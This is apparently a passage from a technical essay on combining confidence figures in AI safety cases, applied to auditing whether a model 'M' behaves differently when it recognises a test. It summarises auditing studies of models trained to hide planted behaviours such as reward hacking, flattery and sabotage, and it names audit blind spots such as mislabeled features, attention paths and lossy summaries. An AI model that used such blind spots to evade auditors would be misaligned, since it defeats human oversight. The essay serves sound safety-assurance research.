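Bloomfield and Rushby say that they "plucked" the inputs "from the air", and one of those inputs does not fit the published results. A mixture of 5% and 30% cannot produce a false-pass rate of 33.07%. The published results are all correct if an incorrect system passes a bad oracle about 86% of the time. Perhaps someone entered 30% for a pass and 5% for a failure, and the software scaled the two figures to total 100%. With the printed 30%, the false-pass rates would be about 13.7% and 7.6%. The effect of the prior does not depend on which figure they intended.

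### The same network for M

The network can be adapted to the case for M. Suppose the developer used one list of signs that mark a task as a test, both to train M to ignore those signs and to decide which feature labels the agent should search for. If the list lacked a sign, the omission would both leave a fault in M and hide that fault from the agent.

| Node | Counterpart in the case for M |
|---|---|
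| Specification | The list of signs that mark a task as a test |
| Testability | Whether engineers can try the list and the search on cases whose answer they know |
| System | M, which is "correct" if its answers do not depend on whether it represents a task as a test |
| Oracle | The agent, the labels and the graphs together |
| Test result | The agent's report, which is a "pass" if it is clean |

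Bloomfield and Rushby's diagram also has a node for how the team generates tests, but they leave it out of the calculation. The counterpart of that node here is the choice of audited tasks.

The network assumes that a bad software oracle rejects half of the correct systems. This assumption needs changing for an AI interpreter, because a broken one would probably pass nearly everything. Misleading labels, missing paths and failed interventions all lead to reports that show no problems.

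Suppose there is a 30% chance that the interpreter is broken in this way and always gives a clean report. When it works, it gives one on 95% of good models and 5% of bad ones. The miss rate is then

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%,

and a clean report raises confidence from 50% to 74%. Making the working agent perfect would reduce the miss rate only to 30%. If checks on known cases cut the chance of a broken interpreter to 10%, the miss rate falls to 14.5% and a clean report gives 87%. The developer therefore gains more from checking the interpreter first than from improving an interpreter that may be broken.

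### Rates from planted behaviours

These numbers are invented too. To measure real rates, a developer needs models whose hidden behaviour is already known. Researchers make such models, called model organisms, by deliberately training a behaviour into them. For M, engineers could train some copies to write more careful code whenever they represent a task as a test, train other copies on harmless data, and give the agent both kinds without saying which is which. The share of each kind that the agent reports as clean estimates one of the two rates.

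Most published tests contain only models with a planted behaviour, so they provide a miss rate but no false-alarm rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours include flattery and writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another model write varied texts for the investigated model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools.

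Tools for reading a model's internals helped the agent on some models and made it worse on others. One failure is similar to the case for M. In a model that cheated to pass coding tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

On the same benchmark, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a higher success rate of 59% for a method that trains models to report what they have learned. The best tool for reading models' internals reached 44%.

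A harder test is to find the one hidden cause of many odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had taught it that the reward models used in training favour such habits, and had trained it to exploit this. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent found the cause in 13% of runs, and in 42% when an outer system pooled the findings of many runs. According to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, earlier successes depended on access to the model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without that data, the success rate was 12% to 15% for an agent with a tool that turns activations into sentences, and below 3% for agents without it.

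If an agent detects a share d of bad models and never raises a false alarm, its clean report multiplies the odds that a model is good by 1 / (1 − d). The table applies this formula to a 50% prior and treats every failure to identify the behaviour as a clean report.

| Test | Detection rate | Confidence after a clean report, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest group | 22.2% | 56% |
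| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% | 61% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% | 70% |
| *Introspection Adapters* | 59% | 71% |
| Anthropic, hidden cause, reading activations | 12–15% | 53–54% |

To raise confidence from 50% to 95%, a clean report would have to come from an agent that detects about 95% of bad models.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent working on M. It looks for one specified influence, while these agents had to work out what was wrong from scratch. A newer language model would probably also do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, and an agent can notice something suspicious without identifying the hidden cause. But Sheshadri and colleagues required ten guesses from every run, so their agent could never conclude that a model was fine, and their figures don't show how often it would have.

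### Tests that include harmless models

Two tests from 2026 measured false alarms as well as detections. In one, reported in *RSI Control* (October 2026), an AI auditor flagged 68% of tampered models and 36% of benign ones, so a clean report was about twice as likely for a benign model as for a tampered one. If a model has a 50% prior probability of being benign, a clean report raises that to 67%. The auditor questioned the models but did not read their internals.

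In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of Anthropic's audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a human auditor used them to identify all five models correctly. With only three saboteurs, though, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, at the 95% confidence level.

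The agent's summary exposed only one of the three. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always recorded the sabotage, but it lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour. A clean summary was therefore much weaker evidence than clean notes would have been, so M's developer should measure the miss rate of whichever document goes into the safety case.

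### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

A detection rate measured on planted behaviours applies to M only if an agent would find M's own faults about as easily as the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arose more diffusely.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects whether a model's habit can be identified from its activations. They used seven methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and tuned the training so that the versions showed each habit about equally often. A second model then answered questions about their activations, and an investigator tried to name the habit from the answers. The investigator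 succeeded 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time on models that had picked up the habit by imitating another model's outputs. Models that acquired the habit during an otherwise normal stage of training were also among the hardest to investigate.

However, more realistic models can also be easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 published models by a gentler method. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, improved most at revealing the hidden rule where general ability recovered most. Among 19 of the models with planted habits, it also worked better on those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

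So a planted behaviour can be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and nobody can yet correct for the difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats it as unclear whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to natural behaviours. M's developer could plant the dependence on tests by several methods, including imitation, and use the lowest detection rate. That rate would be cautious for the training methods tried, but M's own training might have produced a dependence that is harder to find than any of the planted ones.

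Another approach is to study a natural behaviour under conditions that should make it stronger or weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6's ability to recognise tests. They translated the model's activations into sentences at 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the transcript as test-aware if any sentence mentioned a test. The count rose when they pushed the activations towards test awareness, fell when they pushed them the other way, and never rose when they made the test prompts more realistic. They also counted two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work as test-aware, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

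The method also missed cases. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the sentences revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because the method sampled only 50 points in a response thousands of tokens long. Even a perfect version would show only whether M represents a task as a test, not whether M's answers depend on that.

### What the search could have found

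An agent's miss rate is an average over all the ways in which the claim could be false. Suppose the developer thinks that, if M's answers do depend on tests, the influence takes one of three routes:

| Route of the influence | Chance, if the claim is false | Agent's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A correctly labeled test feature | 50% | 10% |
| A test feature with a misleading label | 20% | 90% |
| The attention patterns, which the graphs leave out | 30% | 100% |

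The overall miss rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.3 × 100% = 53%. A clean report therefore raises confidence only from 50% to 65%, even if the agent raises no false alarms. If the agent never missed a correctly labeled feature, a clean report would raise confidence to 68%. If all the behaviours the developer planted had worked through correctly labeled features, the measured detection rate would have been 90%, and the clean report would have seemed to justify 91% confidence.

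Running the same agent again adds little confidence. After one clean report, if the claim is false, it is probably false in a way the agent can hardly detect, so a second clean report is likely whether or not the claim is true. Even if the second run's mistakes are independent of the first's, confidence rises only from 65% to 68%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude more generally that additional evidence should be diverse, meaning that it should be surprising, given the existing evidence, unless the claim is true.

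For M, removing the signs of a test from the audited tasks would provide such evidence. Suppose this experiment detects 80% of real dependences, whatever route they take, and never raises a false alarm. If M's answers stay the same, confidence rises from 65% to 90%.

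## Calculating the effect of remaining doubt on overall confidence

The calculations so far treat the agent's report as a single piece of evidence with one overall miss rate. An assessor may find it easier to judge each link of the argument separately and then combine the judgements. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby give rules for doing this, starting with the evidence and working up one argument step at a time to the top claim.

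At the bottom of the argument, they use the posterior probability of the useful claim given the measured one. If a step has only one subclaim, they multiply confidence in the subclaim by confidence in the sideclaim, and by a further factor if the inference itself is uncertain. With values of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, confidence in the parent claim would be 0.684.

Confidence is harder to calculate for a step with several subclaims, because the right rule depends on how the subclaims support the conclusion. The argument may need all of them, they may be separate grounds for the same conclusion, or each may cover a different situation.

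### Subclaims that must all be true

If an argument needs A, B and C, its confidence is the probability that all three are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

This is the conditional chain, which follows from the definition of conditional probability and does not require the claims to be independent. However, the assessor has to judge each claim as if the earlier ones were true.

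In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues consider the claim that a developer would take an AI system offline within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Monitoring has to detect the attack within a day (48% confidence), the developer has to update the safety case within five days of that (81%), and someone has to shut the system down within one more day (56%). Each later figure is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, so confidence in the claim is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%.

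If the subclaims are independent, supposing that one is true doesn't change the probability of the others. The assessor can then use the product rule, multiplying the subclaims' unconditional probabilities.

An assessor who doesn't know how the subclaims depend on each other can still add up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The argument fails if at least one subclaim is false, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

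doubt in the parent claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

Adams and Levine state the general theorem that the uncertainty of a sound deduction's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The sum is exact only if no two of the doubts can be justified at once. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly give the condition as independence. Two independent doubts of 10% make a total of 19%, not 20%, because both are justified in 1% of cases, which the sum counts twice.

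### Separate evidence for the same claim

Suppose testing and static analysis both support the claim that a program has no unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby picture all the ways the claim could be false as an area, part of which each piece of evidence rules out. Confidence in the claim is the share that at least one of them rules out:

c₁ + c₂ − overlap.

If the two are independent, static analysis rules out the same proportion of what testing covers as of everything else. The overlap is then c₁ × c₂, and the formula simplifies to

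doubt in the parent claim = d₁ × d₂.

If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubts are 5% and 10%. Assuming these doubts are independent, multiplying them gives a combined doubt of 0.5%, so overall confidence rises to 99.5%.

At the other extreme, the stronger evidence may already rule out everything the weaker evidence does. The weaker evidence then adds nothing, so confidence in the parent claim is the larger of the two figures. The larger figure is also a safe lower limit when the overlap is unknown. For two sources at 49% each, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the different assumptions and investigating further if the answer changes much.

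The product of doubts has another weakness, which they don't discuss. Their figure for each piece of evidence is a posterior, so it includes the assessor's prior belief. Suppose she was already 90% confident that the program had no unreachable code. Static analysis that leaves her at 90% adds no support. If testing alone takes her to 95%, the two together therefore justify 95%, but the product of doubts gives 99.5%. If she had started at 50%, the correct figure would be about 99.4%, provided that the two methods make independent errors. The rule is therefore reliable only if each figure measures what the evidence itself established.

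### Subclaims about different situations

Some steps divide the possible situations into groups that don't overlap. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of the total risk in each group, confidence in the parent claim is the weighted average

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

Suppose one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30%, and everything else for 10%. Confidence that the system handles each of these is 90%, 95% and 80%, respectively. The average, weighted by share of risk, is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99%, the confidence in the sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete, gives an overall confidence of 89.6%.

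This average is the chance that the system copes with a situation drawn at random according to the weights. The chance that it handles *every* group cannot be higher than 80%, the lowest of the three. For example, 70% of the tasks M's customers give it might be web programming, 20% data analysis and 10% control software, with confidence of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 respectively that M's answers do not depend on tests. The average would then be about 0.90, but an assessor should be at most 50% confident that this is true of all three kinds of task.

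The next table applies all the rules to three subclaims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. For the chain, the second and third figures become 0.89 and 0.95 when the assessor assumes the earlier subclaims are true. The average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and treats each figure as confidence within its own group.

| Rule | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must be true; dependence unknown | At least 0.55 |
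| Product | All must be true; independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | All must be true; each judged given the earlier ones | 0.761 |
| Weighted average | Each covers a separate group of situations | 0.865 |
| Maximum | Same claim; evidence overlaps completely | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | Same claim; independent evidence | 0.997 |

The choice of rule can matter more than the accuracy of the figures. When the subclaims depend on each other in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian belief network, like the one for the test oracle.

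### Why they dropped the product and the sum

Bloomfield and Rushby used to apply the product or the sum of doubts at every step, because a sound argument needs all its claims to be true. In August 2025 they added a note to their earlier paper saying they no longer recommended either for general use.

Both rules ignore how the argument is organised. Multiplying step by step gives the same answer as multiplying all the figures at the bottom of the argument together, however the developers arranged the steps in between. Deleting a branch along with its evidence therefore raises the calculated confidence in the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby answered that the remaining claims would no longer entail the conclusion, so the logical assessment would detect the deletion. But a confidence measure that rises when someone removes evidence is not much help in deciding what evidence to collect.

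The other problem is that confidence falls as a case grows, so a thorough case would look worse than a superficial one. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components. Each component would need about 99.3% confidence to give 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim, because 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. The sum of doubts requires almost the same figure. In a case with a hundred components at 99% each, the product would be 37%, and the doubts would add up to 100%, which guarantees no confidence in the main claim.

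The 2025 rules avoid this by letting diverse evidence raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby still use the product where the argument needs every subclaim, as in the shutdown example. They also suggest running both old calculations as a supplement, because they are highly sensitive to a single weak subclaim.

### Figures for M

The case for M is a chain of this kind. The figures below are invented, and each supposes that the links above it hold:

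| Part of the argument | Confidence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Agent link | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Label link | 0.85 | 0.765 |
| Model link | 0.90 | 0.689 |
| Scope sideclaim | 0.95 | 0.654 |

The label link is almost certainly false as originally worded, so the 0.85 applies to the weaker claim that no wrong or missing label kept the agent from seeing an influence on M's answers.

The chance that the finding about the audited tasks is sound is 0.689. Extending it to customers' tasks requires the scope sideclaim, which lowers the chance to 0.654. Adding up the same doubts gives 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40, so confidence is at least 0.60. If the four confidence figures were unconditional probabilities, the chance that everything holds could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.85, the lowest of the four.

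Averaging the four parts to get 0.90, as a developer might prefer, isn't justified here, because the parts aren't about different situations and the argument needs them all. Bloomfield and Rushby come close to this mistake in their testing example. They average 99% for the specification, 97% for the tests and 92% for the oracle to get 96%, then switch to a Bayesian network because the average ignores how the three depend on each other.

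Dependence between the links of a chain can raise overall confidence, although it is a danger when the developer wants separate grounds for a claim. If the same language model wrote the labels and ran the search, evidence that it searched well gives some reason to expect better labels. Confidence in the label link, given that the search link holds, should then be higher than the unconditional figure.

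### A broken link does not make the claim false

The argument has a 0.654 chance of being sound. This differs from the chance that the claim about M is true, because a broken link in the argument leaves the claim unsupported but does not make it false, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's logical assessment.

To correct for this, the assessor needs an estimate of how likely the claim would be without the finding. Suppose that is 0.5. Then

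P(claim) = 0.654 × 1 + 0.346 × 0.5 = 0.827.

The product is therefore a lower bound on confidence in the claim. It equals that confidence only if every broken link would guarantee that M's answers depend on tests. The 0.5 should be lower if the way a link broke is evidence against the claim. For example, if the label link fails because somebody finds a mislabeled test feature that changed M's answers, the claim is false and the remaining probability is zero.

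Some methods keep uncertainty separate instead of converting it into a probability straight away. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents confidence in each part of an argument as a combination of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In those terms, the finding about M gives belief of 0.654, no disbelief and uncertainty of 0.346. A decision-maker who saw only the combined figure of 0.827 could not tell how much of it came from multiplying the uncertainty by 0.5.

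The correction works only if the link figures are the assessor's confidence *after* reading the report. If she settled on 0.654 before the agent ran, she has to treat a faulty set-up like the broken interpreter that always gives a clean report. The chance that the claim is false and the set-up faulty is 0.5 × 0.346 = 0.173. If a sound set-up never gets the answer wrong, her confidence in the claim after a clean report should be

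0.5 / (0.5 + 0.173) = 0.743.

This is eight points below 0.827 only because of when she made the estimate. Developers will usually measure the reliability of labels and agents beforehand, so they could easily make this mistake.

### Adding the behavioural experiment

Suppose the engineers also remove the signs of a test from the audited tasks and M's answers stay the same. The assessor thinks there is a 0.80 chance that this result establishes the claim about customers' tasks. If the experiment and the agent's finding are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.346 × 0.20 = 0.069, and confidence rises to 0.931. If they are fully dependent, the weaker argument adds nothing and confidence is 0.80.

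The truth lies between these figures, because the two arguments share a weakness. Both use the audited tasks, so both need the scope sideclaim, and their combined confidence can't exceed 0.95. To allow for this, the assessor should take the sideclaim out of both arguments, combine what is left, and put the sideclaim back once:

- The agent's finding, for the audited tasks alone: 0.689.
- The experiment, for the audited tasks alone: 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.842.
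- Both together, if otherwise independent: 1 − 0.311 × 0.158 = 0.951.
- Extended to customers' tasks: 0.951 × 0.95 = 0.903.

The experiment adds considerable confidence, but assuming independence would have overstated the result by about three points. The overlap could be even greater if the same engineers chose the signs of a test for both pieces of work.

The correction for broken links should come last, after the two arguments are combined. If both arguments fail, the claim might still be true, so the correction would raise the combined confidence from 0.931 to 0.965. Applying the correction to each argument first gives 0.827 and 0.90, and multiplying the remaining doubts then gives a combined confidence of 0.983, which is too high because it counts the assessor's original 0.5 twice.

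### A sideclaim rule that subtracts too much

Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result of every step by confidence in its sideclaim. In their own example, this has the odd effect that adding good evidence lowers confidence. Testing alone gives 95% confidence that the program has no unreachable code, and adding static analysis raises it to 99.5%. The step's sideclaim is that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence in it. Multiplying gives 0.90 × 99.5%, or about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone.

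They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But in their calculation diversity takes confidence away. The multiplication assumes that nothing supports the claim if the sideclaim is false. In fact, if testing and static analysis turn out to share their blind spots, the developer still has the test results. The worst case is complete overlap, in which the claim keeps the 95% from testing:

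0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95% = 99.05%.

With this fallback to the better source, extra evidence can never reduce confidence merely because its independence is uncertain. The fallback is the same correction as for M's broken links, with 95% in place of 0.5.

Plain multiplication is more accurate when the whole step depends on the sideclaim. If a hazard analysis missed most of the hazards, showing that the system handles the listed ones is little reason to call it safe. An assessor should therefore ask how much support would remain if each sideclaim were false. Little would remain without the scope sideclaim about M, because neither the agent nor the experiment examined customers' tasks.

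### Which residual doubts a developer may ignore

Bloomfield and Rushby sort the residual doubts in a finished case into four classes by comparing the risk they pose, meaning likelihood combined with the worst consequences, with a threshold for concern. The examples here apply the classes to M:

| Class | Definition | Possible example for M |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt poses a risk above the threshold | A test feature may act through the attention patterns |
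| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | A feature that influenced an answer has no label |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold | Only ten such features, each unlikely to matter |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold | Labels contain spelling mistakes |

A significant doubt cannot stay in the case as a residual doubt. The developer has to treat it as an ordinary defeater and remove or mitigate it. The developer may leave negligible doubts out of the calculation, and may also leave out minor ones after showing that they are manageable as a group.

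Summing the doubts is useful for that check. If each unlabeled feature has a 0.1% chance of hiding an influence, ten of them add at most 1% to the doubt, whether or not they are independent. A hundred could add as much as 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that ten static analysis warnings needing manual review might be acceptable, but a hundred would not.

The developer can estimate the chance that a residual doubt will have no impact and include that figure in the calculation, instead of ignoring the doubt. This is the better choice for doubts that nobody has listed. Suppose the developer thinks each of M's three links has a 3% chance of an unlisted fault that matters, and the earlier figures didn't allow for this. Multiplying 0.654 by 0.97³ gives 0.597. Each doubt looks small enough to ignore, but together they lower confidence by almost six percentage points.

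Sorting the doubts is harder than it looks from the table. Barrett and colleagues tried to sort the doubt that monitoring might not detect a new kind of cyberattack in time. They found no method in Assurance 2.0 for assessing the risk, and nobody could say how much harm an unforeseen attack would do. They expect the same difficulty across frontier AI. One response is to argue that the developer could limit the damage from any kind of failure, which doesn't require predicting the failure.

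### From confidence to risk

A decision to deploy M depends on what happens if the argument is wrong as well as on how likely that is. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two in a formula for overall risk:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok.

P_ok is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_not-ok is the risk without the argument. Suppose the risk is the chance of a serious incident in M's first year, and the developer estimates 0.1% with a correct argument and 2% without one. With the agent's finding alone, P_ok is 0.654 and

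R = 0.654 × 0.1% + 0.346 × 2% ≈ 0.76%.

Over nine tenths of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so making M safer in the case where the argument is right would hardly change the total. Adding the behavioural experiment raises P_ok to 0.903 and cuts the risk to about 0.28%. If the developer instead relied on the agent's finding alone and had people review M's code before anyone used it, the risk would be about 0.24%, provided the review reduced R_not-ok from 2% to 0.5%.

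The formula uses 0.654, not the corrected figure of 0.827. R_not-ok is the risk *absent the argument*, so it already includes the possibility that M is fine anyway. Using 0.827 would count that possibility twice and give 0.43%, a little over half the right answer.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies the same formula to catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. For example, a report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, using an argument that has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Confidence in a very low risk estimate is therefore limited by how strong the case is for trusting the argument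 behind it.

### Which link to improve first

In a chain, raising a link's confidence from c to c′ multiplies the total by c′/c, so making the weakest link perfect would raise the total most. In M, the weakest link is the label link, and making it perfect would raise the total from 0.654 to 0.769. But no link will become perfect, and some are much easier to improve than others.

Barrett and colleagues propose an order for dealing with defeaters. Those that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would require the widest changes to the system or the argument if they proved justified. Settling these early avoids wasting work on parts that may have to go. Scarce experts or equipment can also be a reason to bring a defeater forward. For the rest, they calculate a score:

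score = (w_P × probability + w_I × impact) / (w_E × effort).

The probability is the chance that the defeater will prove justified. The impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top claim. The team estimates the effort on a scale from 0 to 1. A team with few staff can use the weights to count effort more heavily.

In Barrett and colleagues' example, one defeater is that past cyberattacks went undetected for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. With all weights at 1, the detection problem scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the shutdown problem scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. The impacts are so much smaller than the probabilities that they barely affect the scores. The detection problem would still score 1.25 and rank first even if refuting it had no effect on confidence. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how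 sensitive the order is to the weights, and a developer should do so.

The next table applies the score to M. The gains are calculated assuming that further work could raise the agent link to 0.98, the label link to 0.95, the model link to 0.92 and the scope sideclaim to 0.98.

| Part of the argument | Probability that the doubt is justified | Gain in overall confidence | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
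| Agent link | 0.10 | 0.058 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Label link | 0.15 | 0.077 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Scope sideclaim | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Model link | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.9 | 0.13 |

The agent link scores highest because rerunning its code with a positive control takes little effort. The label link offers a larger gain but needs three times the effort.

The developer should first check whether a test feature acts through the attention patterns, even though this doubt concerns the model link, which has the lowest score. If it does, the graphs can't support the claim, and better labels or a more careful search of those graphs would be wasted. Defeaters that require the widest changes take precedence regardless of score, and this doubt is one of them. The developer could start with the paired interventions on M, with attention frozen and then recomputed.

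Adding the behavioural experiment to the case changes the order again. Because the experiment partly compensates for a fault in the agent, the labels or the graphs, removing all doubt about the label link would raise confidence only from 0.903 to 0.922. Nothing compensates for a fault in the scope sideclaim, because both arguments rely on it, and removing all doubt about that sideclaim would raise confidence to 0.951. With the experiment included, the developer would gain more from repeating it on real customers' tasks than from any further work on the labels.

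## Objections to numerical confidence and the alternatives

The calculations for M combined figures that an assessor had to judge, such as 0.85 for the label link, using rules that somebody had to choose. Critics object that the assessor may have no real basis for the figures, and that a rule that works in its inventor's example may give an absurd answer elsewhere.

### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

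Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods. Five use Bayesian belief networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative, and one takes a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results stayed believable. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods. They could not test the other three this way, because the inventors had published no example that could be reproduced or sensibly varied.

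In one group of counterexamples, averaging hides a weak subclaim among many strong ones. Suppose a system is safe only if its developers have dealt with 20 hazards, and confidence that they have done so is 95% for 19 of the hazards and 5% for the last. The average is 90.5%, although one hazard is almost certainly unresolved.

Another counterexample is a Bayesian network for a system with two hazards, in which confidence in the system's safety is supposed to depend on whether the hazard list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 89.996% to 86.404%. The inventors' own figure of 85% for the list gave 89.460%. These three results lie on a straight line that reaches about 86.4% when confidence in the list is zero, so built into the network is an assumption that the system would probably be safe even if the list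 were worthless. Nothing in the argument supports that assumption.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the methods. Most of the inventors offered a single worked example with a plausible answer. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students. Its method's results differed from the students' judgements by roughly one step on a five-point scale, about as much as the students' own judgements varied when they assessed the same conclusion twice. But the team apparently used the same data to set the method's parameters and to test it. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might beat the alternatives on average, but they want controlled experiments or historical studies to show this before anyone uses such a method to decide whether to release a critical system.

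### Rejecting unsound arguments first

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids both counterexamples because people must judge an argument sound before anyone calculates confidence in it. No competent assessor would accept a subclaim with 5% confidence or a hazard list with 0.01%, so the assessment would end before that calculation. Their rule of multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim also makes the result depend strongly on the hazard list. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, the rule gives 89.9% for the good list, 76.5% for the original one and 0.009% for the hopeless one.

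They call these values appropriate. But as with M's broken links, the last value is a reasonable figure for the argument, not for the system's safety.

A third counterexample shows that the average depends on how finely the subclaims are divided. Averaging two subclaims at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, and answer that a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. That is true of evidence, but if the ten subclaims are parts of the original one, each is at least as likely to be true as the original. Weighting each subclaim by its share of the risk is a better answer. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, its ten parts cover a twentieth each, and the average stays at 72.5%.

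The reply about soundness depends on a person recognising the weak subclaim. Suppose the interpreting agent clears M on 20 kinds of coding task, and one of its findings is wrong because it passed over a test feature labeled "numbered instructions". All 20 entries in the report look alike, so the assessor accepts them all and gives each 95% confidence. The assessor has then missed the weak subclaim in the logical check and can't find it through the calculation either, whichever rule they use.

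The developer could apply Assurance 2.0 strictly and treat a step that nobody can check as unsupported. The reply would then hold, but the case would stop before anyone calculated anything. Or the developer could have another AI system check the steps. Suppose each of M's three links has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the checker accepts every sound link but rejects only 60% of unsound ones. A link that passes still has a 4.3% chance of being unsound. If all three links pass and their faults are independent, the chance that all three are sound is 88%. With a checker that rejects 95% of unsound links, that chance is 98%.

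The developers must test the checker on links with known faults to find out which checker they have. They therefore need a numerical measure of its reliability before they can trust its logical judgement, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby prescribe making the logical judgement first.

### How high the figures have to be

If all its parts must hold, even a sound argument needs very high confidence in each part to reach high confidence overall. Barrett and colleagues calculated in 2025 that an argument with seven components needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Their illustrative figures, which ranged from 60% to 90%, gave about 17% overall by the product rule and a guaranteed minimum of zero by the sum of doubts.

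Confidence of 99.3% seems hard to justify for some of these components, such as the claim about shutting down the AI system within a day, which depends on executives accepting the cost. Showing from a track record, at the 95% confidence level, that such claims hold 99.3% of the time would require about 430 comparable claims that all turned out to be true, and no AI developer has shut down its systems that often.

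Diverse evidence relaxes the requirement, as it did for M. The figures can also be useful without being accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby have said that the values for higher-level claims have little significance in absolute terms and are better used to compare arguments. For example, M's label link is the weakest part of the chain whether an assessor gives it 0.70 or 0.89, provided the other figures are about right.

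### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the figures less dependent on one person's opinion. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as macroeconomist and regulatory policy analyst. The panel answered each question for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. Instances that changed their answers less between rounds had more weight in the final average.

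The researchers first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had appeared after the model's training data ended and whose outcomes were already known. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration is a limited achievement on its own, because if 40% of the questions resolve as "yes", someone who answers 40% to every question is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

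The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was justified. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the defeater that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, was 19%. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times, the standard deviations were only four to seven percentage points.

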